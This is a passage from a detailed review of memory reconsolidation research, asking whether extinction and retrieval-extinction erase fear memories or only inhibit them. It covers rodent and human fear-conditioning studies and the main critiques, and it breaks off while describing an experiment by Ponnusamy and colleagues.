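# Memory reconsolidation: can a learned association be erased rather than inhibited?

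## Fear conditioning, extinction and what erasure would mean

Memory reconsolidation is the proposed process by which a memory that retrieval has made changeable becomes stable again over the following hours. People and animals can learn to stop fearing something, but the fear usually comes back, which suggests that the training suppressed the original memory rather than erasing it. Much of the interest in reconsolidation comes from the possibility of preventing this return. If retrieval does make a memory changeable, safe experience in the next few hours might rewrite the original memory, so that the fear would not come back. Researchers disagree about whether this happens and about what evidence would show it. Similarly, training an artificial neural network to stop producing some piece of knowledge may only mask that knowledge.

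Most of the evidence comes from fear conditioning. A neutral cue (the conditioned stimulus, or CS), such as a tone or a coloured square, comes just before something unpleasant (the unconditioned stimulus, or US), usually a mild shock. After a few pairings, the cue alone produces fear. Extinction is the repeated presentation of the CS without the US until the fear response declines. Exposure therapy works similarly. A patient with a spider phobia encounters spiders repeatedly without harm and becomes less afraid.

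### One experiment, and how to measure fear

In *Memory for Extinction of Conditioned Fear Is Long-lasting*, Quirk (2002) gave rats seven pairings of a tone with a footshock. An hour later the rats heard the tone 20 times without a shock, enough to extinguish the fear. Quirk then tested them with the tone after a delay of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 10 or 14 days. More fear returned at longer delays, and by day 10 it had recovered completely. Comparison with control rats that had undergone conditioning but no extinction ruled out the possibility that fear memories grow stronger with age.

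The measure of fear was freezing, which is the usual one in rodents. *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction* defines freezing as the absence of all visible movement except breathing, and researchers normally report the percentage of time an animal spends freezing.

The most common measure in people is the skin conductance response, a brief rise in how well the skin conducts electricity as the sweat glands become active. Volunteers typically see two cues, one that sometimes comes with a shock (the CS+) and one that never does (the CS−), and researchers treat the difference between the two responses as conditioned fear. That difference can be small even when conditioning succeeds. In *Orexin A Differentially Influences the Extinction Retention of Recent and Remote Fear*, one group of 21 people averaged 0.83 to the CS+ and 0.69 to the CS− at the end of conditioning. Some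 laboratories also measure how strongly people startle at a sudden noise while the cue is present, or ask them how much they expect a shock.

### How extinguished fear returns

An older and simpler theory predicts none of what Quirk saw. The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 represents an association by a single number, V, the strength of the link between CS and US. On each trial V changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

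where λ is the strength that the US can support and α and β set the speed of learning. When the shock stops coming, λ is zero, and V shrinks by the same proportion on every trial. With αβ at 0.2, for instance, 20 extinction trials leave about 1% of the original strength. At V = 0 the animal is in the same state as one that never had a shock, so on this model extinction simply is unlearning. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes that prediction as the main weakness of the model and of many like it.

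Fear can return after extinction without any new pairing of cue and shock, which is evidence against the idea that extinction erases the original association. This return of fear takes three main forms.

Spontaneous recovery is the return of the response over time, as in Quirk's rats. Pavlov noticed it in the 1920s.

Renewal is the return of extinguished fear outside the place where extinction happened. A rat might learn a fear in chamber A, undergo extinction in chamber B, and show the fear again when returned to A. *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviewed several decades of such experiments, many from Bouton's own laboratory. Renewal also occurs, though less strongly, in a third chamber where neither conditioning nor extinction took place, so leaving the extinction chamber is enough to bring the fear back. Long extinction training does not eliminate renewal. In one experiment,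 fear had disappeared after about 20 extinction trials but still renewed after 84. Other laboratories saw renewal after more than 160 trials, and 100 trials gave no better protection than 20.

Reinstatement is the return of fear to an extinguished tone after the animal receives a few unsignalled shocks, meaning shocks without the tone. Researchers often test the tone a day later. In Bouton's experiments, fear of the tone returned only if a rat received the shocks in the chamber where the test would take place. The rat learns to fear the chamber, and this background fear affects its response to an extinguished tone far more than its response to a tone that never went through extinction.

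Bouton and others concluded from these results that extinction adds a second memory, roughly "this cue is safe here", and leaves the first in place. The cue then has two meanings, and the context determines which one the animal retrieves. Context includes the room, but also a drug state, a mood or the passage of time, so on this view spontaneous recovery is a form of renewal in which the changed context is time. One piece of evidence for linking the two effects is that the same treatment reduces both. If a brief light or sound occurs now and then during extinction, presenting it again just before the test reduces spontaneous recovery and renewal, presumably because it reminds the animal of extinction.

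The safety memory seems to depend on context much more than the fear memory does because it is learned second. Animals treat the first thing they learn about a cue as the general rule and the second as a local exception. Bouton cites experiments in which a cue trained from the start as a safety signal keeps its effect in new places, so inhibitory learning is not always tied to its setting.

The effect also occurs in people, but more weakly. Bouton describes a study in which students with a fear of spiders had one session of graded exposure to a tarantula, either in a room or on an outdoor patio. A week later, about 30% of the distress the session had removed returned when they encountered the spider in the other setting, compared with about 7.5% in the same setting.

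### Does extinction also weaken the original memory?

Even if extinction adds a new memory, it could also remove part of the original. Bellfy and Kwapis (2020) argue in *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* that it does both. They point out that the response often returns only partly in recovery tests, and that extinction changes synapses, the connections between neurons, in ways that resemble depotentiation, a reversal of the strengthening that stores the fear.

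The behavioural half of that argument is not very strong. Partial recovery would also be expected if the original memory were intact and the extinction memory were still partly suppressing fear at the time of the test. In Quirk's rats, fear recovered completely rather than partially, yet they lost it faster the second time, so the extinction memory had survived too. Such faster relearning, known as savings, is a standard sign that part of an apparently lost memory remains.

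Barad (2006), in *Is extinction of fear erasure or inhibition?*, notes that depotentiation, the reversal of synaptic strengthening, works in the laboratory only within minutes to an hour of the original strengthening. It is therefore a poor explanation for the extinction of a fear that is days old, though it might explain very early extinction. Barad discusses experiments in which Myers and colleagues extinguished rats' fear either 10 minutes or 72 hours after conditioning. All three forms of return of fear were large after extinction at 72 hours, but none appeared after extinction at 10 minutes. Similarly, drugs that block one type of calcium channel prevented extinction when it began an hour or more after conditioning, but had no effect when it began at once. Barad concluded that there are two kinds of extinction, and that the early kind looks like erasure.

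Few patients are treated within 10 minutes of a trauma. For older fears, the evidence suggests that the memory largely survives extinction. *Memory retrieval, reconsolidation, and extinction* (Ferrara, Kwapis and Trask, 2023) cites work in which the changes at the inputs that store the fear were still there after extinction. Extinction may also weaken the memory somewhat.

### Consolidation, and a third possibility

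Consolidation, the process that turns a new memory into a lasting one, helps make sense of the 10-minute result. For a few hours after learning, a memory is fragile. Neurons have to make new proteins to keep it, and a drug that blocks protein synthesis in that period can leave the animal with no sign of the memory later. After that, the same drug has little effect, and a rat's conditioned fear will last for the rest of its life. (Researchers also use "consolidation" for a separate, much slower change in which some memories come to depend less on the hippocampus.) The reconsolidation hypothesis holds that retrieval can return an old memory to something like the early, fragile state. The change from stable to modifiable is called destabilisation, and the return to a stable state is called reconsolidation.

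Some researchers doubt that the drugs in these experiments prevent storage. Miller and Matzel, in *Retrieval failure versus memory loss in experimental amnesia*, argue that synapses store information within milliseconds, and that amnesia after such treatments reflects, at least in part, a failure to retrieve information that is still there. *Rethinking Memory Impairments* (2025) takes a similar view, with its main emphasis on retrieval cues. *Unraveling the impenetrable nature of amnesia* (2006) includes a letter inviting contributions to a journal's special section on the question, which the letter described as never completely resolved after decades of research.

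A fear response can disappear for three reasons. Erasure means that the stored basis of the association no longer exists, or that something else has replaced it, so no cue or test can bring it back. Inhibition means that the association remains but new learning suppresses the response. Loss of access means that the association remains and nothing is actively suppressing it, but the usual cue no longer reaches it. These explanations predict different results in the tests above and in two others. The first measures savings, or faster relearning of the fear, and the second directly stimulates the engram, the set of cells and connections that physically store the memory, which researchers can now activate in mice.

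| Test | Erasure | Inhibition | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery | None, after any delay | Fear returns as time passes | Possible, if access improves with time |
| Renewal | None, in any place | Fear returns outside the place of extinction | Fear returns if the new place supplies a missing reminder |
| Reinstatement | No more fear of the CS than in an animal that never learned to fear it | Fear returns, mainly where the shock occurred | Fear returns if the shock acts as a reminder |
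| Savings | Relearning at a beginner's pace | Usually fast relearning, but slow while the animal still retrieves extinction | Fast relearning once a pairing restores access |
| Direct stimulation of the engram | No fear | Fear, if the stimulation overcomes the inhibition | Fear, though the CS itself produces none |

The view in the last column, loss of access, is the hardest to refute with behaviour alone, because a supporter can always reply to a failed test that nobody has yet found the right reminder. Stimulating cells directly is a stronger test, although it could fail because the experimenters stimulated too few of the right ones.

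### Why an absence of recovery is weak evidence

If fear returns in these tests without a new pairing of the cue and the shock, the association was not completely erased. But erasure is only one of several possible explanations when fear does not return.

A test given too soon after extinction can miss a surviving memory. Quirk's rats recovered all their fear within ten days, which a test on the day of extinction alone could not have revealed. Renewal is hard to detect when conditioning and extinction take place in the same chamber and only the test is elsewhere, and Bouton's reinstatement experiments found no return of fear when the shocks were given in a chamber other than the one used for testing. Fear that is absent on one test may still return on another, since the three forms of return seem to have partly separate mechanisms. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility*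 cites evidence that lesions of the fornix, a fibre tract of the hippocampus, abolish reinstatement but spare the other two, and that lesions of the hippocampus abolish renewal but spare reinstatement.

Some procedures reduce recovery by making the safety memory easier to retrieve, such as presenting the reminder cue or carrying out extinction in several places. Bouton describes an experiment in which rats learned a fear in one chamber and had extinction in three others, which greatly reduced renewal in a fifth. The same treatment was less effective in rats that had learned the fear in three chambers. The balance between the two memories had shifted, but the fear memory need not have been damaged. Strong enough inhibition can therefore produce the same results as erasure on every behavioural test in the table.

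Slow relearning does not prove erasure either. Even a well-suppressed memory often speeds relearning, an effect called savings. Rabbits that have learned and then lost a conditioned eyeblink, for example, relearn it significantly faster than beginners learn it. But rats relearning a fear after many extinction trials can be slower than beginners. Bouton and a colleague found this in rats whose original memory other tests showed to be intact, apparently because the rats were still retrieving the memory of extinction.

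The same caution applies to the rats that had extinction 10 minutes after conditioning. Their fear did not return in any of the three recovery tests, which is about as strong as behavioural evidence for erasure gets, but Barad still acknowledged that other interpretations were possible.

### How dependable is spontaneous recovery in people?

All of this assumes that fear returns after ordinary extinction alone. A study can show that a procedure prevents the return of fear only if fear returns in the comparison group. The assumption is fairly safe in rats but less so in people.

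In *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 242 studies that had tested for spontaneous recovery in adults. They did not average the results. Nearly every study had added its own manipulation, such as a drug, a night without sleep or a different kind of extinction, so they could not estimate recovery even for untreated volunteers. Although researchers have used the method steadily for two decades, there is still no agreed figure for how much fear should return in a typical person.

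Most laboratories test 24 hours after extinction, and the review tentatively suggests that recovery is strongest at this delay. Several studies found less recovery after one, two or four weeks than after a day, while one with 219 participants found that delay made no difference. These results are surprising if people are like Quirk's rats, whose fear kept rising until day 10. Part of the explanation may be that some studies tested the same people twice. The first test presents cues without shocks, which adds a little extinction and could well reduce recovery in the second. In people, a longer delay is therefore not necessarily a harder test of whether extinction lasts.

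The measures are also a problem. Skin conductance and startle, the two most used, often give conflicting results on whether fear has returned. In one experiment with a six-day gap, people reported fear of the cue but their skin conductance showed none. Many researchers also convert their data into an "extinction retention index", which adjusts a person's response at the later test for how strongly they responded earlier. The adjustment is sensible, but Anderson and colleagues cite an earlier review that found 16 ways of calculating the index in only 37 studies. Many of the scores these methods produced from the same data correlated only weakly. A researcher with 16 formulas to choose from has a good chance of finding one that shows an effect.

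Reassuringly, when 18 volunteers went through the whole procedure three times, at least 12 weeks apart, their individual levels of recovery were correlated and did not change significantly. Recovery also tends to be greater in people with post-traumatic stress disorder than in controls, which suggests that the test measures something real, though results for other anxiety disorders are mixed. Anderson and colleagues call the literature promising but "not yet methodologically mature".

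The control group is the first thing to check in any experiment that claims to have stopped a fear from returning. If fear returns only slightly in people who had ordinary extinction, the experiment can hardly detect a benefit. If it returns strongly on one measure and not at all on another, the conclusion may depend on which measure the researchers chose to report.

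## The view that retrieval lets a memory be rewritten

Karim Nader, Joseph LeDoux, Marie Monfils, Daniela Schiller, Elizabeth Phelps and Jonathan Lee have done much of the work on the reconsolidation of fear. On their view, an animal remembers the version of a memory it stored last, so a drug or safe experience could remove a fear by interfering while the brain is storing it again. The evidence for drugs is older and much more extensive than the evidence for safe experience.

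### Amnesia after a reminder

In 1968 Misanin, Miller and Lewis trained rats to associate a white noise with a footshock. They then gave the rats an electroconvulsive shock, a current through the head that causes a seizure. *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings* reports that a seizure straight after the training disrupted the memory but a seizure a day later did not, as consolidation theory would predict. However, when the rats heard the noise again just before the delayed seizure, they lost the memory.

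With or without the extra noise, the delayed seizure struck a memory of the same age. So a memory's vulnerability could not depend on age alone. It also seemed to matter whether the memory was active at the time. (This is the Miller who later argued with Matzel for retrieval failure, so one of the discoverers of the effect does not take it as proof of erasure.)

Most researchers at the time believed that a memory consolidated only once. Lee, Nader and Schiller (2017), in *An update on memory reconsolidation updating*, write that this belief kept the finding from getting much attention until work on specific brain circuits revived interest in it. A seizure also disturbs the whole brain, which makes it a poor tool for finding where a memory is stored or what maintains it.

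### Blocking protein synthesis in the amygdala

The view revived with experiments that used a drug on a much smaller target, the lateral and basal nuclei of the amygdala. The amygdala lies deep in each temporal lobe, and researchers believe that these nuclei store the link between a tone and a shock. Earlier work had shown that anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins, prevents a fear memory from consolidating if it reaches these nuclei shortly after training.

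Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000), in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*, asked whether anisomycin could also disrupt a fear memory that had already consolidated. They conditioned rats to fear a tone, waited a day, played the tone again as a reminder and then infused the drug into the lateral and basal nuclei of the amygdala. On later tests the rats showed amnesia for the fear. The same happened when the reminder came 14 days after conditioning, so the drug was not just interrupting the memory's initial consolidation.

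The argument depends on two control conditions. Rats that received anisomycin without a reminder kept their fear, so the drug did not just damage the amygdala or weaken every memory in it. Rats that received the drug six hours after the reminder also kept their fear, and they differed from the amnesic rats only in the timing of the drug. The reminder had apparently opened a period of vulnerability that ended within six hours. Researchers now call this period the reconsolidation window.

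These controls show that the reminder and the timing matter. They do not show what happened to the stored connections, because a rat that cannot retrieve an intact memory will not freeze either. Later experiments therefore added the standard tests for the return of fear. *A Naturally-Occurring Histone Acetyltransferase Inhibitor Derived from Garcinia indica Impairs Newly Acquired and Reactivated Fear Memories* describes one such experiment with garcinol, a drug that interferes with an enzyme that helps cells switch on genes. Rats heard the tone a day after conditioning and received garcinol in the lateral amygdala an hour later. The researchers tested them that day, the next day, a week later, after three unsignalled shocks in a new chamber, and finally in a chamber the rats had never seen. The loss of fear lasted through the whole series, whereas fear usually returns in such tests after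 ordinary extinction.

### From retrieval to restabilisation

The theory that grew out of these experiments has four steps.

1. The tone activates the cells that store its link with the shock. This is retrieval.
2. Calcium flows into the active cells and sets off enzymes that stimulate the proteasome, the cell's machinery for breaking down proteins. The proteasome breaks down some of the proteins that held the synapses in their strengthened state, and the cells take some receptors in from the synapse's surface. This is destabilisation.
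3. The cells make new proteins to rebuild the synapses. Anisomycin acts here.
4. Within about six hours the rebuilt synapses are stable again, and the same drug no longer has any effect. This is restabilisation, the end of reconsolidation.

Retrieval does not always destabilize a memory. Lee and colleagues stress that an animal can retrieve a fear memory, and show the fear, while the memory stays stable.

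Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from experiments that block both the destabilization of a retrieved memory and its rebuilding. If the memory is never destabilized, the cells have nothing to rebuild, so anisomycin, which stops protein synthesis, should not harm it. *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews several results of this kind. Suzuki and colleagues found that blocking one type of calcium channel, or the CB1 receptor on which cannabis acts, protected a fear memory from a drug that stops protein synthesis. In another experiment, lactacystin, which stops protein breakdown by disabling the proteasome, protected a memory from anisomycin in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. If anisomycin caused amnesia merely by poisoning cells, we would not expect lactacystin to prevent it.

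Researchers can also promote destabilisation. Lee and colleagues describe experiments in which a reminder was too weak to destabilise the memory, so drugs given afterwards had no effect on it. When the researchers stimulated CB1 receptors or NMDA receptors (glutamate receptors that many forms of learning require) during the reminder, the later drug did impair the memory. Destabilisation therefore seems to be an active process with its own chemistry, separate from retrieval and rebuilding.

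Lee and colleagues also rely on a broad parallel with ordinary consolidation. Treatments that cause amnesia work soon after learning and soon after retrieval, and learning something that competes with the memory impairs it at both times. Some drugs, such as strychnine in small doses, strengthen a memory when given after learning, and other compounds do so after retrieval. All of these effects disappear if the treatment comes too late. The parallel is good evidence that something is unsettled for a few hours after retrieval, but weaker evidence about what is unsettled, because critics of consolidation dispute the interpretation of the original experiments too.

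### Why retrieval might make a memory changeable

Rats encounter anisomycin only in the laboratory, and it would be odd for animals to have a mechanism whose only effect was to put useful memories at risk. Reconsolidation is usually explained as a way to keep memories up to date, since retrieval is a sign that a memory is relevant now and the present situation may contain something worth adding to it. Schiller and others have concluded that a memory reflects the last time someone retrieved it more than the original event.

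The usefulness of updating does not prove that it happens. An animal that stored "this cue is safe here" as a separate memory would also adapt to new circumstances, and it would still know that the cue was once dangerous. That might be better where predators come and go. The case for updating has to rest on experiments showing that new information enters an old memory.

Several experiments suggest that retrieval lets a memory be rewritten, though in some of them the fear gets stronger. In *Enhancement of fear memory by retrieval through reconsolidation*, mice received a single shock on entering a dark compartment. Before the shock, they took about 20 seconds to go in. A day later they hesitated for about 400 seconds, and the experimenters removed them as soon as they entered, without another shock. Two days after that, the mice waited about 1,550 seconds. Blocking protein synthesis prevented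 the increase. In *GluR2 endocytosis-dependent protein degradation in the amygdala mediates memory updating*, rats received two weak footshocks at retrieval and showed more fear on a later test. This increase required receptors to be removed from synapses in the amygdala.

The mice became more afraid even though nothing bad happened to them on their second visit. A reminder by itself is therefore not a harmless first step in therapy. On the updating view, its effect depends on what follows it.

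Some of the clearest examples in people do not involve fear. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers learned one list of objects and later a second. If the experimenters reminded them of the first list before they learned the second, they included objects from the second list when they tried to recall the first. In a similar experiment, people practised tapping a sequence with their fingers, recalled it, and then learned a different sequence, which made them less accurate at the original. However, a large study by other researchers tried several times to repeat the finger-tapping result, both exactly and in modified forms, and failed, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

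Updating a memory differs from erasing it, and proponents of this view have not always used the two words consistently. Quirk, Paré and colleagues (2010), a group that included Monfils and Schiller, called a symposium paper *Erasing fear memories with extinction training*. Seven years later, Lee and colleagues wrote that in all these procedures the initial memory "is not 'erased' but rather incorporates new information". The difference is smaller than it sounds, because if safe information has fully replaced the link that produced the fear, that already counts as erasure, even though the person may still know that the blue square used to come with a shock.

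### Extinction within an hour of a reminder

If reconsolidation exists to take in new information, safe experience at the right time should be enough to rewrite a memory without a drug. Monfils, Cowansage, Klann and LeDoux tested this in rats in 2009, introducing the procedure now known as retrieval-extinction. Schaeffer (2021) describes the behavioural experiments in *Extinction-Reconsolidation Boundaries*, a set of notes on the paper that shares its title.

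Monfils and colleagues gave rats three pairings of a tone with a shock. A day later the rats went through extinction, hearing the tone 19 times without a shock. The five groups differed only in the gap between the first tone and the other 18. One group had no gap, and the others waited 10 minutes, 1 hour, 6 hours or 24 hours. The rats were tested again a day later and a month later. Fear recovered in the groups that had no gap or waited 6 or 24 hours. In the 10-minute and 1-hour groups, freezing stayed about where it had been at the end of extinction.

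The one-hour gap between the first tone and the rest also prevented fear from returning in other ways. Fear did not renew when the rats went back to the chamber where they had learned it, and five unsignalled shocks did not reinstate it. After ordinary extinction, fear returned in both cases.

Monfils and colleagues also tried to teach the fear again. After one new pairing of tone and shock, rats from the 1-hour group regained less fear than rats given ordinary extinction. In a further experiment with five new pairings, the 1-hour group acquired less fear than rats that had never before had a tone–shock pairing.

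This last result is usually counted in favour of the procedure, and it is good news for someone hoping to treat a phobia. As evidence for erasure, it is ambiguous. If the memory had been erased, these rats should have learned at the same pace as beginners. They learned more slowly, so something from the earlier training must have survived. On the updating view, the memory survived in a rewritten form, in which the tone now predicts nothing, and this slowed the new learning. But strong suppression can also slow relearning, as it did in Bouton's experiments.

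The result bears on how retrieval-extinction could work if the theory is right. An early account of the work in the LeDoux Lab's *2008 SfN Abstracts*, a collection of summaries for the Society for Neuroscience meeting, describes the procedure as one that blocks reconsolidation. Extinction would then act as a substitute for anisomycin, and the unstable memory would be lost because the brain fails to store it again. Updating, by contrast, requires the brain to store the altered memory. Slow relearning fits updating better, because a rat that had merely lost the memory would learn the association as quickly as a rat new to it.

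Other experiments from Monfils's laboratory found the same protection. *Learned together, extinguished apart* used a light instead of a tone, and extinction 10 minutes after a single flash again prevented spontaneous recovery. In *Appetitive behavioral traits and stimulus intensity influence maintenance of conditioned fear*, rats received either a milder or a stronger shock during conditioning. A day after extinction, no group showed a significant rise in freezing, with or without the reminder, but after 21 days the reminder made a clear difference (p = 0.002).

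### A change at the synapse

Monfils and colleagues also looked for a physical difference. AMPA receptors carry most of the fast signals by which one neuron excites another, and GluR1 is one of the proteins that make up these receptors. Cells can attach a phosphate group to GluR1 at a position called serine 845, which helps keep receptors available to the synapse. Removal of the phosphate often accompanies a weakening of the synapse.

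The LeDoux Lab's *2009 SfN Abstracts* report that retrieving a fear memory increases phosphorylation at this position in the lateral amygdala. In the 2009 experiments, a second tone an hour after the first reversed the increase. The same tone, also without a shock, therefore had opposite effects on phosphorylation depending on whether another tone had come shortly before. Proponents took this as an early sign that extinction in the window acts on the synapses that store the fear and does not only add inhibition from elsewhere.

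*The timing of multiple retrieval events can alter GluR1* confirmed the chemical finding but also found that a second retrieval soon after the first can protect the memory from anisomycin. Rats with an established fear heard the tone twice, at various intervals, and then received the drug in the amygdala. When the tones were less than an hour apart, the drug did not impair the memory, but it gradually regained its effect as the interval grew. Without the second tone, the drug caused the usual amnesia. The second tone also removed the phosphate from GluR1, quickly and for a long time.

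This supports the main point of Monfils and colleagues, that a tone soon after a reminder does something different from the reminder. But it raises a problem for the idea that extinction writes into an unstable memory. If a second tone makes the memory resistant to anisomycin, it may have ended the unstable state, and the remaining 17 tones of an extinction session would then come too late to rewrite the memory. Alternatively, the second tone may change the synapse in a way that no longer depends on new proteins. The drug experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Rats that had both tones and then the drug still remembered, so losing the phosphate does not by itself remove the fear.

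### The first experiments in people

Schiller, Monfils and colleagues adapted the procedure for human volunteers in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms* (2010). The article did more than any other to make retrieval-extinction famous. A later reanalysis of the data found that the researchers had misreported which participants they excluded and how they analysed the results, so the article's figures are not reliable evidence.

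The main experiment, as first published, had 65 participants and lasted three days. On day 1, participants watched yellow and blue squares appear on a screen for four seconds each. One colour ended with a mild shock to the wrist on 6 of its 16 appearances, and the other never did. Participants chose a shock strength that was uncomfortable but not painful. In human studies, researchers often give the shock only some of the time, because people otherwise notice very quickly when it has stopped.

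On day 2, 20 people saw the shock-paired square once as a reminder, watched 10 minutes of a television show, and then had extinction. Another 23 had the same reminder but waited six hours before extinction. The remaining 22 had extinction without a separate reminder. Counting any reminder, everyone saw the shock-paired square 11 times that day without a shock. On day 3, they all saw the squares again, still without shocks.

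Schiller and colleagues measured fear as the difference in skin conductance between the two squares, and spontaneous recovery as the change in that difference from the last trial of day 2 to the first trial of day 3. Recovery was significant in the group with no reminder and in the group that had waited six hours. The 10-minute group showed no sign of recovery. The groups also differed significantly in how their responses changed over day 3, which matters because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another do not by themselves show that the groups differ.

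Even without the later discoveries, two features of this experiment would call for caution. First, the measure of recovery relied on one trial from each day, and a single skin conductance response is noisy. Second, the published analysis included only people who had clearly learned the fear on day 1 and lost it on day 2. A rule like this is hard to avoid, since nobody can recover a fear they never had, but it makes the result depend on which cutoff the researchers choose and whether they apply the same one to everyone.

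### A year later, and with two fears at once

Between 10 and 14 months later, 23 of the participants returned to the laboratory to receive four unsignalled shocks and then see the squares again. Schiller and colleagues excluded four who had still shown fear at the end of day 3 or did not respond measurably to the new shocks. That left eight people from the 10-minute group and eleven from the other two groups, which the researchers combined. Fear returned in the combined group but not in the 10-minute group.

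This follow-up is the source of the frequent statement that the effect lasts at least a year, but nineteen people is a very small sample to support it. The difference between the two groups in how much fear returned reached the conventional threshold for significance on a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the difference in advance, but would not have on the more usual two-tailed test. All of these participants had also had a second round of extinction on day 3, so the follow-up did not test the original procedure alone.

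A second experiment, with 18 people in the analysis, tested whether the procedure would affect one fear and leave another alone. Two squares of different colours were paired with shocks, and a third was not. The next day, participants were reminded of only one of the shock-paired squares, followed 10 minutes later by extinction of both. The day after, they received four unsignalled shocks. Fear then returned only to the shock-paired square they had not been reminded of.

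This experiment has the better design because each person was tested on both squares. Differences between people in the shocks they received, how they slept or how much their hands sweated therefore could not explain the result. The result also suggests that a therapist could target one memory without disturbing others, but that a trauma with a dozen triggers might need a dozen reminders.

According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, other laboratories replicated the basic effect several times in rodents and humans over the following years, although its generality remained controversial.

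### Why a short break should make such a difference

In all these experiments the cue appeared equally often with and without the break, so the number of presentations cannot explain why ten minutes of television would determine whether a fear comes back.

The explanation depends on whether the fear memory is stable when the safe trials begin. If it is stable, the synapses that store it resist change, and the brain records the absence of shocks in a separate memory. If it is unstable, its synapses can change, and the brain adds the new information to the memory as the cells rebuild them. *Neurochemical and molecular mechanisms underlying the retrieval-extinction effect* describes this as turning a "CS-fear" memory into a "CS-no-fear" memory, which leaves no separate safety memory for the original fear to override later. The same reasoning accounts for the six-hour groups. Their old memory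 was stable again by the time extinction began, so they formed a separate memory instead. *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* centres on the claim that the procedure depends on destabilising the memory.

Schiller and colleagues raise an objection themselves. The first trial of an ordinary extinction session is also a reminder. If a single reminder destabilises the memory, ordinary extinction should rewrite it too, and the fear should not have returned in Quirk's rats.

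They suggest two possible answers. One is that destabilisation takes time, which fits the timings in their experiment quite well. Extinction without a reminder consisted of 22 four-second squares with 10 to 12 seconds between them, so it lasted about five and a half minutes, less than the reminder group's break. If a memory needs something like ten minutes to become unstable, this extinction would have ended too early to change it. But nobody had measured how long destabilisation takes in people, so this remains a guess.

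The other answer is that the brain treats one isolated presentation differently from a rapid series. Drug experiments give this some support. Lee and colleagues point out that the same drug can have opposite effects on fear depending on how much of the cue an animal has just experienced. After a brief reminder, blocking protein synthesis tends to reduce fear, apparently by preventing reconsolidation. After a long exposure, it can leave the animal more afraid than it would be without the drug, apparently by preventing extinction from being stored. *How Fear Memory is Updated* (2025) cites work in which anisomycin in the hippocampus completely blocked the memory of extinction in rats. Brief and long exposures seem to engage different processes, even though both begin with the same first trial.

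However, LeDoux, Duvarci and Nader report in *Intra-amygdala anisomycin blocks the reconsolidation of briefly reactivated or extinguished auditory fear memories* that anisomycin disrupted the original fear after extinction as well as after a short reminder. If so, an extinction session does destabilise the memory, at least in the amygdala, and the special effect of the break must depend on when the safe trials fall within the unstable period. Schiller and colleagues left it to later research to determine whether timing or grouping explains the effect.

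### Updating, or simply better extinction?

The results from Monfils's rats could all be correct even if the old memory didn't change, because the reminder may just make the extinction that follows more effective. Some drugs that strengthen extinction reduce both fear and its later return, so a stronger safety memory could produce the same behaviour as an updated fear memory. Lee and colleagues concede that this explanation is plausible on the behavioural data alone.

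They reply that retrieval-extinction in rats worked only with reminders of a kind that destabilise memories, which should not be necessary if the reminder merely boosted extinction. They also cite a brain-imaging experiment with people, in which the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps to suppress fear after extinction, was less involved when extinction followed a reminder than when it did not. Its connection with the amygdala was weaker too. If the reminder strengthened ordinary extinction, one would expect more activity in the prefrontal region. This is a reasonable argument against the simplest form of the sceptic's explanation, but it is indirect, because a brain scan shows which regions are active and not what their synapses store.

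An experiment on alcohol seeking is harder to explain. Extinction followed by a brief reminder reduced alcohol seeking about as much as the usual order, in which the reminder comes first. A reminder cannot open a window for training that is already over. Lee and colleagues answer that the reversed procedure may work in some other way, and that this would not show that the normal procedure fails to use reconsolidation. That is logically correct, but it means giving up the simplest account, in which the order of events explains the benefit.

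The case for rewriting is more convincing for the drug studies, because the rival explanations don't easily account for the range of results. Some memories of movements and word lists also appear to change after retrieval, and stronger extinction can't explain this because these memories don't involve extinction. Retrieval failure doesn't easily explain how a drug can enhance a retrieved memory. When a lost fear returns after a reminder shock, Lee and colleagues suggest that the treatment had only weakened the memory and that the shock added enough new learning to restore it.

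That suggestion may well be right in particular cases, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because a fear that returns can be explained by incomplete disruption and a treatment that does nothing by a memory that never destabilised. Lee and colleagues recognise the problem and want a sign of destabilisation that does not depend on whether the treatment later succeeds. They mention one candidate in people. In the minutes after a reminder, before any extinction, activity in the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was more closely linked in people who had the reminder than in those who did not, and the strength of that link predicted how much the reminded group's fear later declined.

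## The view that the old memory survives

Many critics of the erasure account accept that a reminder can affect how much fear comes back, but they think the old memory stays in place. They mostly attribute the effects of retrieval-extinction to stronger extinction, and the results of the drug experiments to loss of access to the memory.

### Is the reminder just a change of schedule?

Retrieval-extinction differs from ordinary extinction only in the break after the first cue. People and animals often remember better when practice is spread out. If the same is true of extinction, the break could strengthen the safety memory without changing the fear memory.

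The evidence that spacing helps extinction is mixed. *The effects of spaced versus massed extinction training on extinction retention* (LeVasseur, Cilley and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which longer intervals between cues improved the memory of extinction. It also cites one in which shorter intervals worked better within a session, although spreading the trials over several days still helped. In the paper's own experiment, rats saw a light 120 times without a shock, over one, two or four days. The schedule made little difference to the fear that remained at the final test, but with only five to eight rats per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

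Spacing alone is also a weak explanation because retrieval-extinction adds only one long gap, after which the remaining cues come at the usual intervals.

A better version of the argument draws on Bjork's theory of retrieval, which holds that practising under varied conditions makes a memory easier to retrieve later. A short session and a long one, ten minutes apart, would count as two different experiences of extinction. Their order should not matter, whereas on the updating view the short session has to come first because it serves as the reminder.

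Baker, McNally and Richardson reported in 2013 that a reminder reduced the recovery of fear in adolescent rats whether it came before or after extinction. Ponnusamy and colleagues made a similar comparison in adult rats in *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction*. They gave 69 rats four pairings of a tone with a shock. Three days later, in a different chamber, one group heard three tones as a reminder, spent ten minutes in the home cage and then heard 50 more. A second group heard the 50 tones first and the three afterwards. A third heard all 53 in one session, and a fourth heard none. The remaining rats underwent extinction ten minutes after conditioning.

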